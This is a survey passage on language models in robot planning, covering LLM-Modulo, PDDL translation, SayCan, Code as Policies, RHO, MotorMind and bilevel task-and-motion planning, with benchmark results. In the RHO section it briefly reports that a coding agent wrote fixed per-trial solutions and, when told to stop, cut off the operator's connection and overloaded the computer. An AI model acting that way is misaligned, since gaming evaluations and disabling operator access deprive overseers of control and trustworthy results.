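Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, concluded that the models were retrieving plans that resembled ones in their training data. They also argued that a language model cannot be doing a search that takes longer on harder problems, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles, it did worse than when it kept its first answer, because it sometimes rejected correct ones.

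Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with external checkers. The model suggests a plan, the checkers report any errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes. The checkers make the system sound, but it is complete only if the model eventually suggests a plan that works. Valmeekam and colleagues had already found that error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans against their PDDL description, led to better plans. A planner that repairs flawed plans also needed less search when it started from a language model's plan than from an empty or random one.

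The model can instead translate the problem and leave all the planning to a classical planner. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models write complete PDDL files from text descriptions. With GPT-4o, this produced correct plans for 60 of 100 Blocksworld problems, compared with 33 when the model wrote the plans itself. When the problems used nonsense names, translation solved 70 and direct planning solved none. The exception was o3-mini, an early reasoning model, which planned well enough on its own that translation brought no advantage.

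Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which weakens the argument from constant time. Each token still takes the same time, but a hard problem can get more tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this reply and objected that the extra working changes the prompt. The first evidence for it was also weak. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o1-preview used on Blocksworld did not track the number of states a search would have to expand.

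### New tasks from a planning competition

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) call a study by Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp a significant turning point in this debate. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The tasks include stacking blocks (Blocksworld), running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, about a hundred times as many as in the 2023 tests of GPT-4.

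The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist. Each model had one attempt per task, and a plan counted only if VAL accepted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. With one attempt per task, a lead of 11 is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner, but Gemini's score refutes the claim that language models cannot plan. Newer models have overtaken both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do today.

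When Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 dropped to 152. Gemini evidently depends very little on familiar words, though other models do so more. In Debnath and colleagues' tests, one language model's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 67.5% to 40% as they renamed more of the predicates.

Random names leave the pattern of preconditions and effects unchanged, so a model might still recognise Blocksworld and recall a known method for it. Bohnet and colleagues went further and rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about moving the nodes of a graph. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large problems in this form, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks, earlier than with ordinary blocks.

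With ordinary blocks, Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. LAMA began to fail or produce unnecessarily long plans at about 25, and an A* planner solved nothing within its 60-second limit. Gemini's result is narrower than it sounds because each goal block started in its own tower, so a fixed procedure gives the shortest plan: remove everything above each goal block, then stack the goal blocks in order. Gemini could find and follow that procedure, whereas the classical planners had to search. When two goal blocks shared a tower, Gemini still solved about 58% of problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans on the standard problems were always the shortest possible.

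Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the type of problem. Bohnet and colleagues take this to mean that the model simulates the task step by step. Its published reasoning summaries are consistent with this interpretation, since they list the blocks above each goal block and then describe removing them one by one.

### Guarantees and cost

A robot can make a language model's plans sound by checking each one with VAL before it moves. But VAL can't ensure that the model finds a plan whenever one exists, and the robot also needs a way to recognise when none does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten impossible tasks among 50, and the four models tested recognised them in under 10% of attempts. One of the models was the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite,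 so the best current models may do much better. Even so, a complete search that finds no plan proves that a task is impossible, which a model's statement cannot do.

Proving that a plan is the shortest is even harder than finding a valid one. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp accepted any valid plan. Requiring the shortest plan would have made scoring difficult at that size, because nobody knows the shortest plan for many large tasks. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), the best optimal planner solved only 281 of 900 tasks from the same competition within five minutes each.

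That planner also uses a language model without weakening the guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain and a proof, in the programming language Lean, that the heuristic never overestimates. Lean checks the proof, and A* then uses the heuristic on new tasks without calling the model again.

The clearest gain was in a domain where a worker walks one way along a path, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. A heuristic that ignores deletions treats a used spanner as good as new, so it cannot see that the worker has walked past too many. GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic counts them. With L loose nuts, C usable spanners in hand and D steps to the end of the path,

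h = L + max(0, L − C) + D

If there are fewer than L spanners in hand and still ahead combined, the planner abandons that state. LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 spanner tasks. A* with LM-cut, a standard heuristic that ignores deletions, solved 30, as did Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Over all 900 tasks, Scorpion solved 221, and it did better than LeanPlan in four of the ten domains. LeanPlan's proofs hold only for tasks that meet certain assumptions. It checks these assumptions before searching, and it rejected three of 1,170 test tasks for not meeting them.

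Language models contribute to other parts of planning in similar ways. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used one to evolve heuristics that work in any domain, and the best solved more unseen tasks than the strongest hand-made heuristic. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) replaces search with a program, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, that produces a plan for any task in a domain. The model then tries to prove in Lean that the program is complete. For ten of 13 domains, its first program solved all six small test problems, and the other three needed one correction each.

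This division of labour can save money. Pereira and colleagues gave each planner five minutes of processor time and 8 GiB of memory per task, which an ordinary laptop can supply, whereas a frontier language model runs on data-centre hardware. Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average. At Gemini's 47 reasoning tokens per step, a 200-step plan would use about 9,400 tokens, which would cost roughly 19 cents at the price Pereira and colleagues paid for GPT-5.6 Sol's output. The heuristic would then cost as much as about 90 such plans. A robot that faces the same kind of task every day would soon need more plans than that, but one that rarely meets the same kind of task twice might do better to ask the model directly.

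### When the description is incomplete

Each competition task is given as text that correctly lists every object, starting fact and operator, so neither the language models nor the planners have to find out anything about the world. A robot has to get those facts from its sensors. In tests with images as input, He and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still did better when it used PDDL and a planner.

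Agents can plan worse when they have to ask for the facts than when they are given them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues first gave the model a full description and had it return a complete plan, and the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. In a second version, the model acted one step at a time and could call tools to read the description or inspect the current state. The attempt ended if the model tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. The best score fell to 40%, even though the agent could have read everything first, planned, and then carried out the plan. The agents mostly acted without checking the state, and most failures came from attempting an action that was not possible at that moment.

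The operators may also be missing. In Kamale and Berenson's robot tasks, the system had to work out the rules from a demonstration. When GPT-5.5 wrote plans directly, without being told to reason step by step, 67% of them matched the demonstrated task. For the older o3, the figure was 53% with the same method, but 80% when it wrote PDDL through PDDL-ART's cycle of checks and a classical planner found the plan.

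## Language models that choose skills or write robot programs

A language model can suggest steps for a chore without planning operators because people have written so much about chores. But that text does not describe the particular robot or what is in front of it. A model told about a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that cannot use one. Engineers therefore have to connect the model's suggestions to what the robot can do in its current surroundings.

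### Scoring skills as useful and possible

SayCan, from Google, was the first clear statement of how to make this connection. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a mobile robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For an instruction i and a current state s, the skill with description ℓ gets the score

score(ℓ) = P(ℓ | i, earlier steps) × P(success | s, ℓ)

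The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to each skill's description as the next step of its reply. SayCan uses these probabilities instead of letting the model write freely. The second factor comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict future reward. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the prediction estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds its description to the reply, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest.

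Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the robot is facing a counter with an apple on it and no sponge in view. Three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Useful | Possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The language model gives its highest score to a skill that cannot work yet, while the value function gives its highest to one that would not help. Multiplying the two scores ranks finding a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises and that skill ranks first in the next round, so the value function acts as a precondition without anyone having to write one.

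Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct sequences in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The value functions made the most difference for 11 instructions that could start partway through a task, where the right step depends on the current state. SayCan chose a correct sequence for 64% of these with the value functions and 18% without them.

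In SayCan, the language model caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping too early on long tasks. A current model would probably make fewer of these errors, but it would not improve the robot's skills. When the researchers added skills for handling drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

### Looking more than one step ahead

SayCan scores only the next skill, so it cannot account for how one step affects a later step's chance of success. Suppose a robot needs a hook to pull a box within reach. The easiest grip on the hook works 95% of the time, but leaves so little of the hook free that the pull then works only 10% of the time. A more awkward grip works 80% of the time, and the pull after it works 70% of the time. The easy grip is better if only the first step counts, but its chance of completing both steps is 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10,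 compared with 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for the awkward grip.

Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, built a system that makes this calculation before the robot moves. A language model translates the instruction into goal facts, such as On(box, rack), and proposes sequences of skills. For each sequence, the system searches for the grips and positions a₁, …, a_H that maximise

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

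where Q is the estimated chance that a skill succeeds, and learned models predict each state from the one before. If no complete sequence reaches the goal, the system builds one skill by skill, still using predicted states. It then executes a plan only if a predicted state satisfies the goal facts.

Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs on a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. On tasks where early steps constrained later ones, versions of SayCan and its successor completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished at most 20% of the tasks. However, like PDDL-ART, Text2Motion received the positions of all relevant objects.

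### From written feedback to video

SayCan also has no good way to respond when a skill fails despite a high estimated chance of success. Its successor, *Inner Monologue* (2022), addressed this by adding feedback to the language model's prompt. According to Ahn and colleagues, the feedback could come from a success detector, a person or a description of the scene. If the sponge slips from the gripper, for example, the prompt can include the failure, and the model can choose to try again.

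Such feedback helps a robot recover, but it may come too late to help with planning. When Lin and colleagues gave their version of Inner Monologue a description of every state the robot had been in, it did about as well as their version of SayCan. Feedback that the pull has failed does not identify the robot's grip on the hook as the cause.

Written descriptions also leave things out. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, instead fed sensor data directly into the language model. PaLM-E encodes images and robot states as vectors and inserts them where the sentence refers to them. Its image encoding is similar to that of the later π0. The whole network is trained end to end. Its output is still text, so a separate policy has to carry out each short instruction. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) notes that training on web and robot data together gave better results than training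 on single tasks.

General-purpose models now routinely accept images and video, so developers no longer need a special architecture for this. They adapt such models to robots with further training. Google calls the result an embodied-reasoning model, and Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, give reading the needle on a pressure gauge as an example of what it should do. Google released the successor to ER 1.6, ER 2, in July. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes it as a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training data on embodied-reasoning tasks.

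ER 2 takes text, images, video and audio, and outputs text. Developers list the tools it can call, such as a VLA for arm movements or a navigation program, and the model chooses which to call and when. It also uses live video to check whether a step has worked, doing much of what Inner Monologue used separate detectors for.

That judgement is still imperfect. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could sort video frames into five levels of task progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and it was right 57.4% of the time. It was better at identifying when something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of nearly a second is small enough for moving on to the next step, but may be too large when a cup is almost full.

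### Programs as plans

A language model can also write a program for the robot instead of choosing one step at a time. *Code as Policies* (2022) introduced this approach with a prompt that contains example commands, each followed by the code that carries it out. Given "put all the toys in the box", the model might write:

```
for toy in detect("toy"):
    pick(toy)
    place(toy, "box")
```

Here `detect` runs an object detector, and `pick` and `place` are control functions. The model can also call a function that does not exist yet and define it afterwards. A loop handles any number of toys, and a program can calculate positions or react to sensor readings while it runs. Because a program has a fixed meaning that a computer can execute, this approach fits the strict definition of a neuro-symbolic system better than SayCan. But the code does not describe what `pick` changes in the world,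 so there are no preconditions or effects to check before the robot moves.

Functions like pick can hide much of the difficulty. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks and varied how much the functions did for them. Success fell as the researchers replaced ready-made functions with basic ones, such as finding an object's pixels or calculating joint angles. With only the basic functions and one attempt, no model matched the researchers' own programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time after debugging. Newer models would probably come closer. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, also identifies the link to the physical world as the main bottleneck, because code is discrete while movement is continuous and partly random.

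Letting the models revise their programs helped, and most did better when they could read the program's printed output and error messages. Adding camera images made the results worse, but adding a VLM's written description of what had changed in the scene improved them. Fu and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to combine code with images of a physical task. They applied these findings in CaP-Agent0, which rewrites its program during the task, generates several candidates each time and reuses nine functions from earlier successful programs.

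### Searching for a program before deployment

CaP-Agent0 can call language models up to 66 times in one trial, and the robot has to wait for the answers. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, moved this work to an earlier stage. RHO (Robotics Harness Optimization) searches for a whole repository, meaning a collection of code files, that controls the robot:

1. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, receives a repository and a record of how it performed. It edits the files, runs them in a simulator and reads the errors.
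2. RHO runs the old repository R and the new one R′ on the same few tasks. It normally accepts R′ only if its total reward is higher: Σ s(R′) > Σ s(R), where s is a task's reward between 0 and 1.
3. RHO keeps repositories that do best on at least one validation task, unless the others already cover those tasks. A program that is good only at passing objects between two arms can therefore survive and improve later.
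4. At the end, RHO deploys the repository with the highest average reward.

For the two main benchmarks, no language model writes or corrects code after deployment, but the program still uses learned models for perception. It calls a network that finds objects from a text description and, when that network's confidence is low, it calls Molmo, a VLM that points to named objects.

Robosuite consists of the seven tasks from CaP-X, with 100 trials each. RHO practised on ten trials per task. LIBERO-PRO changes either the objects' positions or the instruction in LIBERO tasks, and RHO practised only on the unchanged versions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

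| System | Robosuite | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| RHO | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| CaP-Agent0, revising as it goes | 68.3 | 18.2 |
| CaP-Agent0, one attempt | 24.0 | – |
| π0.5 | – | 12.8 |
| OpenVLA | – | 0.0 |

On Robosuite, RHO effectively matches the full CaP-Agent0 without the earlier system's repeated calls to language models. RHO succeeded in 490 of 700 trials and CaP-Agent0 in 478. RHO was better at passing an object between two arms (86 successes to 20), while CaP-Agent0 was better at restacking cubes (89 to 54).

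The lead on LIBERO-PRO is much larger, but RHO, unlike CaP-Agent0, had practised in the same simulator. π0.5's low average mostly reflects the changed instructions. Fu and colleagues report that it succeeded about 25% of the time when objects swapped places and less than 1% when the instruction changed, which fits the evidence that fine-tuned models often ignore instructions.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues argue that the search is necessary, because a single session with the same kind of coding agent produced a program that scored only 30% on Robosuite. But that session cost $3.19 and the full search cost $2,821, so the comparison does not show whether the better result came from the search method or the extra spending.

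The best program includes many small techniques learned from practice. For example, it measures the offset between the gripper and a held object, checks that the arm can reach a grasp before attempting it, and makes a new plan when a step fails. On a third benchmark, where a language model stays in control, RHO improved the model's prompts, tools and surrounding code. Success on the hard tasks rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, with 27% fewer tool calls.

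Giving a coding agent this much freedom also caused trouble in a preliminary run. When the researchers told the agent to stop writing fixed solutions for individual trials, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. The researchers then isolated the agent from the scoring system and the benchmark's data.

All of RHO's tests were in simulation. Its developers expect the programs to work on real robots once engineers adapt the vision functions and retune the numerical settings, but they have not shown this. *RoboAuto* (2026), a later program-search system, left RHO out of some comparisons because the code for RHO's robot experiments was not public. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) tries to make such programs more robust before deployment. A second model reads the program and proposes further scenes and tasks, and the first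 model then uses them to improve the program.

### A general model that moves the arm directly

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a general-purpose VLM choose short movements, such as "move left 40 mm", "rotate 15 degrees" or "close the gripper", instead of using learned skills or generated programs. A fixed controller converts each movement into joint motion and reports what the robot actually did.

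The same VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, divides the task into subgoals, proposes the next few movements, and checks whether each subgoal has been achieved. While the arm is moving, a separate call to the VLM checks for problems and can cancel any queued movements. In one real-world run, this monitoring caught the gripper heading for a bowl instead of the cube it was meant to pick up.

The researchers gave MotorMind no robot demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO tasks and four kinds of change to them. Here it is alongside a π0.5 that had been fine-tuned on LIBERO (success in per cent):

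| Change | MotorMind | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 98.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 58.3 | 98.3 |
| Objects altered | 46.7 | 95.0 |
| Positions swapped | 51.7 | 36.7 |
| Different target or goal | 58.3 | 23.3 |

Without LIBERO training, π0.5 failed every time. MotorMind is less reliable on familiar tasks, but its performance drops much less when the goal changes. These figures are not comparable with RHO's because the set-up and the mix of changes were different.

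On a real robot arm, MotorMind succeeded in 95% of 120 attempts to put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery in a bowl or box, including attempts in which a person moved or replaced the object partway through. Its main drawback is that it is slow, taking 223 seconds on average for an unchanged simulated task, compared with 6 seconds for π0.5.

The VLM's individual decisions were often poor. In a separate test with still images, it picked the expected next movement 36% of the time and got none of the 19 rotations right. It judged whether a movement had brought the subgoal closer with 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. MotorMind succeeds largely because it can try again, and without replanning its success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.7%. Better models should help. GPT-6 Astra chose the expected movement 60% of the time, although it took almost nine seconds per answer. Replacing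 Qwen with GPT-6 Sol raised success on the unchanged tasks to 83.3%.

### Where the knowledge of consequences comes from

All of these systems use what language models have learned from text about how tasks are usually done. They differ in how they find out what an action will do in the physical world.

| System | How it uses existing knowledge | Source of knowledge about physical consequences |
|---|---|---|
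| SayCan | Ranks the next skill | Value functions trained on attempts at each skill |
| Text2Motion | Compares whole sequences of skills | Learned models that predict the next state |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Chooses tools and checks progress | General and embodied-reasoning data, plus live video |
| Code as Policies | Writes a procedure | Training text and the engineers' control functions |
| RHO | Improves a procedure before use | Trials in a simulator |
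| MotorMind | Plans and revises small movements | General training data and the result of each movement |

Text2Motion is the closest to a planner, because it predicts the state after each step and checks the result against a goal. SayCan does not predict the effects of actions. RHO does most of its reasoning before deployment and stores the conclusions as code. People can read that code, but a procedure for stacking cubes is harder to reuse for a new goal than a set of planning operators.

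Where a system gets its physical knowledge also determines what engineers must redo when the robot changes. With a new gripper, SayCan would need new estimates of success, and RHO's program would need new settings and probably more practice. MotorMind's VLM would need no retraining, but it would have to identify the gripper's weaknesses through trial and error. This is acceptable when the robot is handling a cube, which it can pick up again after dropping it, but not when it is handling a glass, which could break.

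## Carrying out a symbolic plan with learned skills

A robot may be unable to carry out a plan even when every precondition holds, because symbolic operators leave out distances, angles and shapes. Press(button) may require an empty hand without requiring the button to be within reach. An early choice can also block a later step. If the robot grips a mug from above, its hand may not fit under the low shelf where the mug has to go. One skill may end in a state that the next cannot start from. A policy that learned to pour from an upright jug may fail if the previous skill left the jug tilted, even though Holding(jug) is still true.

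Extra predicates solve only part of the problem because, as *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* points out, limits that depend on the robot's joints and the shapes around it are hard to capture perfectly in symbols.

### Planning at two levels

Task and motion planning (TAMP) chooses the actions together with their physical details, such as grasps, placements and paths. The paths come from a motion planner, a program that finds a way for the arm to move between two positions without hitting anything. Bilevel planning is a form of TAMP that alternates between choosing symbolic actions and filling in the details. In the 2022 bilevel system, it works like this:

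1. A classical planner finds a symbolic plan.
2. For the first action, a sampler proposes a detailed state to aim for, such as a particular grip on a stick. A simulator then runs the skill.
3. If the skill produces its operator's effects, the program moves on to the next action. If not, it tries another sample. When a step has used up its samples (ten in the experiments), the program goes back and changes an earlier choice.
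4. If no combination works, the planner supplies a different symbolic plan, and the process starts again.

This planner has to keep searching after it finds a valid plan, whereas an ordinary planner can stop there. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 symbolic plans per task in their two hardest settings.

### A failed plan and its repair

In one of those settings, a robot has to press buttons with its gripper or with a stick that it takes from a holder. Suppose the gripper can reach 60 cm from the robot's base, and the two buttons are 40 and 90 cm away. The stick is 50 cm long, and the holder covers its lowest 10 cm.

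The shortest symbolic plan is to press both buttons with the gripper. In simulation the first press works, but the second fails with every sample because the button is 30 cm too far away. The program therefore asks for another plan. The new one presses the first button with the gripper, picks up the stick and presses the second button with that. If the robot grips the stick g cm above its lower end, it can reach 60 + (50 − g) cm. Here are three samples for the grip:

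| Grip height (cm) | Reach (cm) | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | The gripper hits the holder, so the program tries another grip |
| 30 | 80 | The robot picks up the stick but cannot reach the button, so the program goes back to the grip |
| 15 | 95 | Both steps work |

Grasped(robot, stick) is true after both the second and third grips, so the symbols don't show which one is good and which is bad. The program finds the difference only by simulating the next step.

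This search can waste time on plans that will never work. In the two hardest settings, a version that tried one sample per step sometimes solved more tasks at first because it abandoned unworkable plans sooner. It fell behind when both versions had more time. The full procedure can also miss a solution that exists because it tries a limited number of samples.

Newer planners test many samples at once. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists symbolic plans with blanks for the grasps, positions and paths, then fills in a large batch of candidates on a graphics processor. In one task, the robot had to put a packet of crackers on each of two trays, but a drinks can blocked every grasp on one packet. The shorter plans had the robot reach directly for the crackers, while the longer ones had it move the can first.

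TiPToP takes its images before it starts moving and then follows the whole plan without looking again. Most of its failures come from unstable grasps. If a packet slips, the rest of the plan continues as though the gripper were still holding it.

### Learning skills that fit the operators

The main contribution of the 2022 system was learning the skills that bilevel planning needs. People supply the predicates, and the system cuts each demonstration wherever a contact-related fact, such as Grasped(robot, stick), changes. It groups the pieces that have the same effects and learns three things from each group, including an operator and a policy. It gets the operator by comparing the facts before and after, and trains the policy to reproduce the actions that lead from the current state to the state at the end of the piece.

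The third is a sampler, which learns to propose such end states using two networks. One outputs a bell-shaped distribution of possible end states, and the other rejects unsuitable candidates drawn from it. The policy can then aim for a low or high grip, depending on what the rest of the plan requires.

The researchers compared this system with a single network that went directly from the state and goal to an action. Both learned from 1,000 demonstrations per setting, and these are the percentages of new simulated tasks they solved:

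| Task | Bilevel planning | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Covering targets with blocks | 99.4 | 4.6 |
| Opening doors to reach a room | 98.8 | 9.2 |
| Pressing buttons | 83.6 | 0.2 |
| Pouring coffee | 98.0 | 23.8 |

The comparison favours the planning system, which could test its choices in an exact simulator before acting, while the single network could not. A fairer test kept the learned skills and the simulator but replaced the symbolic planner with a network that chose the next skill. This version did well with blocks and doors but poorly with buttons and coffee, where the test tasks had more buttons or cups than the training tasks. It improved sharply when the number of objects matched that in training. Because both systems used the same skills, the symbolic search probably accounts for much of the planning system's success with extra objects.

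Trying several symbolic plans mattered too. In the coffee task, the first plan does not rotate the pot, so it fails whenever the handle is out of reach.

Skills can also fit symbols without any demonstrations. Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler (2022), in *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning*, used reinforcement learning on board games that a robot plays by touching the board. One was Lights Out, in which pressing a field switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn everything off. The symbols are the states of the 25 lights. The agent has K numbered skills, and the basic reward for skill k is

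R(k) = log K + log [q(z′ | z, k) / Σⱼ q(z′ | z, j)]

Here z and z′ are the lights before and after, and q is a learned prediction of what each skill does. If only skill k leads to z′, the fraction is 1 and the reward is log K. If all the skills are equally likely to lead there, the fraction is 1/K and the reward is 0. Training therefore pushes the skills towards different moves, and the planner can use q to predict their effects.

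With a simulated arm, the agent solved 94.9% of Lights Out boards when it replanned after every move. A real arm learned the game on a tablet in about 43.5 hours and then solved all 25 test boards. However, the method tries to learn a skill for every possible change in the symbols. That suits a board game, where each change is a legal move, but a household robot would also try to learn skills it has no use for, such as breaking plates.

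### Handing over between planned and learned movement

A planner that uses learned policies has to bring the robot to a state from which each policy can start. *Decompose and Reorganize* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DR-LfD, a system for two-armed robots. DR-LfD learns from demonstrations where the hand should make contact with each object, and reproduces that contact when the object is somewhere else, so the policy starts from a view that resembles its training data. Before the robot moves, DR-LfD also checks that the robot can reach the required positions and run the policy there safely. If a check fails, the planner can add another movement.

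This arrangement can save a lot of data. Five skills can form 5⁴ = 625 four-step sequences, but people need to demonstrate only the five skills. On two tasks from DexMimicGen, a benchmark for two-armed robots, DR-LfD did better with 100 demonstrations than policies trained by imitation alone did with 1,000. The saving depends on each skill working after whatever came before it, but in Yang and colleagues' tests with coloured cubes, the models often could not place a cube on a new plate even when given the right steps in order.

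Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *SkipVLA*, divide the work more simply. Their system uses a VLA for grasping and placing, and a classical motion planner for the travel in between:

1. A vision program draws three-dimensional boxes around the objects.
2. A small network uses the VLA's own internal features to pick the box that matters next.
3. The motion planner moves the gripper to a point above that box.
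4. The VLA takes over until the gripper opens or closes, and then the cycle repeats.

The small network learns from existing demonstrations. Each time the gripper opens or closes, the nearest object is the training label for the movement that led there, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and the slower MolmoAct2. The table shows successes out of 20 and the average energy the robot's onboard computer used in successful runs.

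| Model and task | Successes, VLA alone | Successes, SkipVLA | Energy, VLA alone (J) | Energy, SkipVLA (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one block in a box | 20 | 20 | 835 | 578 |
| π0.5, two blocks in a box | 18 | 20 | 1,727 | 1,051 |
| π0.5, tower of three blocks | 14 | 17 | 1,976 | 1,631 |
| MolmoAct2, one block in a box | 18 | 19 | 1,877 | 712 |
| MolmoAct2, two blocks in a box | 18 | 20 | 3,237 | 1,562 |
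| MolmoAct2, tower of three blocks | 9 | 11 | 3,830 | 2,167 |

Averaged over the three tasks, SkipVLA cut the computer's energy use per successful run by 52.4% with MolmoAct2 and 29.1% with π0.5. These figures exclude the arm's motors. Each VLA succeeded in five more runs out of 60 with SkipVLA, which is too small a difference to be sure of an improvement.

A clearer gain came in simulation with SmolVLA, a much smaller model. Its success rate on ten short tasks rose from 39% to 77% or 82%, depending on the motion planner, while π0.5 stayed at about 99%. But on three longer tasks, SkipVLA with one of the motion planners slowed π0.5 from an average of 15.7 seconds to 17.8.

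Agrawal and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to shorter stretches of learned control. When a policy makes a small error, it reaches a slightly unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely. In theory, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to T². At that rate, one stretch of 100 steps gives 10,000 units of error, while two separate stretches of 25 steps give 2 × 625 = 1,250. The motion planner separates the stretches by returning the gripper to a familiar position before each one.

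SkipVLA has no operators and does not search for an order of steps, so it would not add a step to open a closed bin. It also works only for picking and placing, because it relies on the gripper opening or closing to detect the end of each skill. When a robot wipes a table, for example, the gripper stays closed throughout.

### Using the planner only to collect data

A planner can also help collect demonstrations for a policy that then runs without it. In *TANDEM* (Sahoo, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a TAMP system did the picking and placing, and a person steered the robot through the steps the system could not do. When the task was to put bread in a closed box, for example, a VLM added an operator for opening the lid, and the planner handed control to the person for that step. The researchers collected 20 complete demonstrations for each of five real tasks and fine-tuned a separate π0.5 model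 on each set.

The fine-tuned models succeeded in 60% of runs on average, up from 0%. A hybrid that kept the planner at run time and used a learned policy only for the steps people had demonstrated succeeded in 17%. This is evidence against always keeping the planner at run time. But the hybrid's policy learned only from those short segments, while π0.5 had extensive pretraining. Each fine-tuned π0.5 model was also tested on the task it had just trained on, so the result provides little evidence about new combinations.

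During data collection, 28 of 30 failed attempts went wrong while the TAMP system was carrying out its plan, and the other two came from faulty predicates or operators.

### Task graphs and a memory of events

For a fixed procedure, such as laying out surgical instruments, engineers can write down the permitted orders of steps instead of having a planner search for one. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a task graph. Each node holds an instruction, the conditions for starting it, the signs of success and failure, and whether a robot or a person should do it. Links between nodes show which steps depend on others.

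A separate memory permanently records every decision and observed change. Suppose the robot uncovers a whiteboard and a person then sprays it with cleaner. When the cameras detect the spray, the system records the event and the graph allows the robot to start wiping. The VLA receives only the instruction for the current step.

The evidence so far is very preliminary. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 231 recordings of a seven-step instrument procedure, then ran 75 trials of single steps. The trials tested a way of directing the VLA's attention, not the graph or the memory. The robot succeeded in all 25 trials with a coloured ring drawn around the target in the camera image. A version trained to attend to the right place without a ring also succeeded in all 25. When the researchers removed the ring from the first version, the robot succeeded in 20 of 25 trials and put an instrument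 in the wrong container in the other five.

That baseline was weak because its instruction referred to the "highlighted" container, but nothing was highlighted. It chose correctly in 5 of 10 trials where the container was ambiguous, as expected from guessing between two containers. The researchers have not yet measured whether the whole system keeps steps in order, detects what a person has done or recovers from mistakes.

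### Checking the plan during execution

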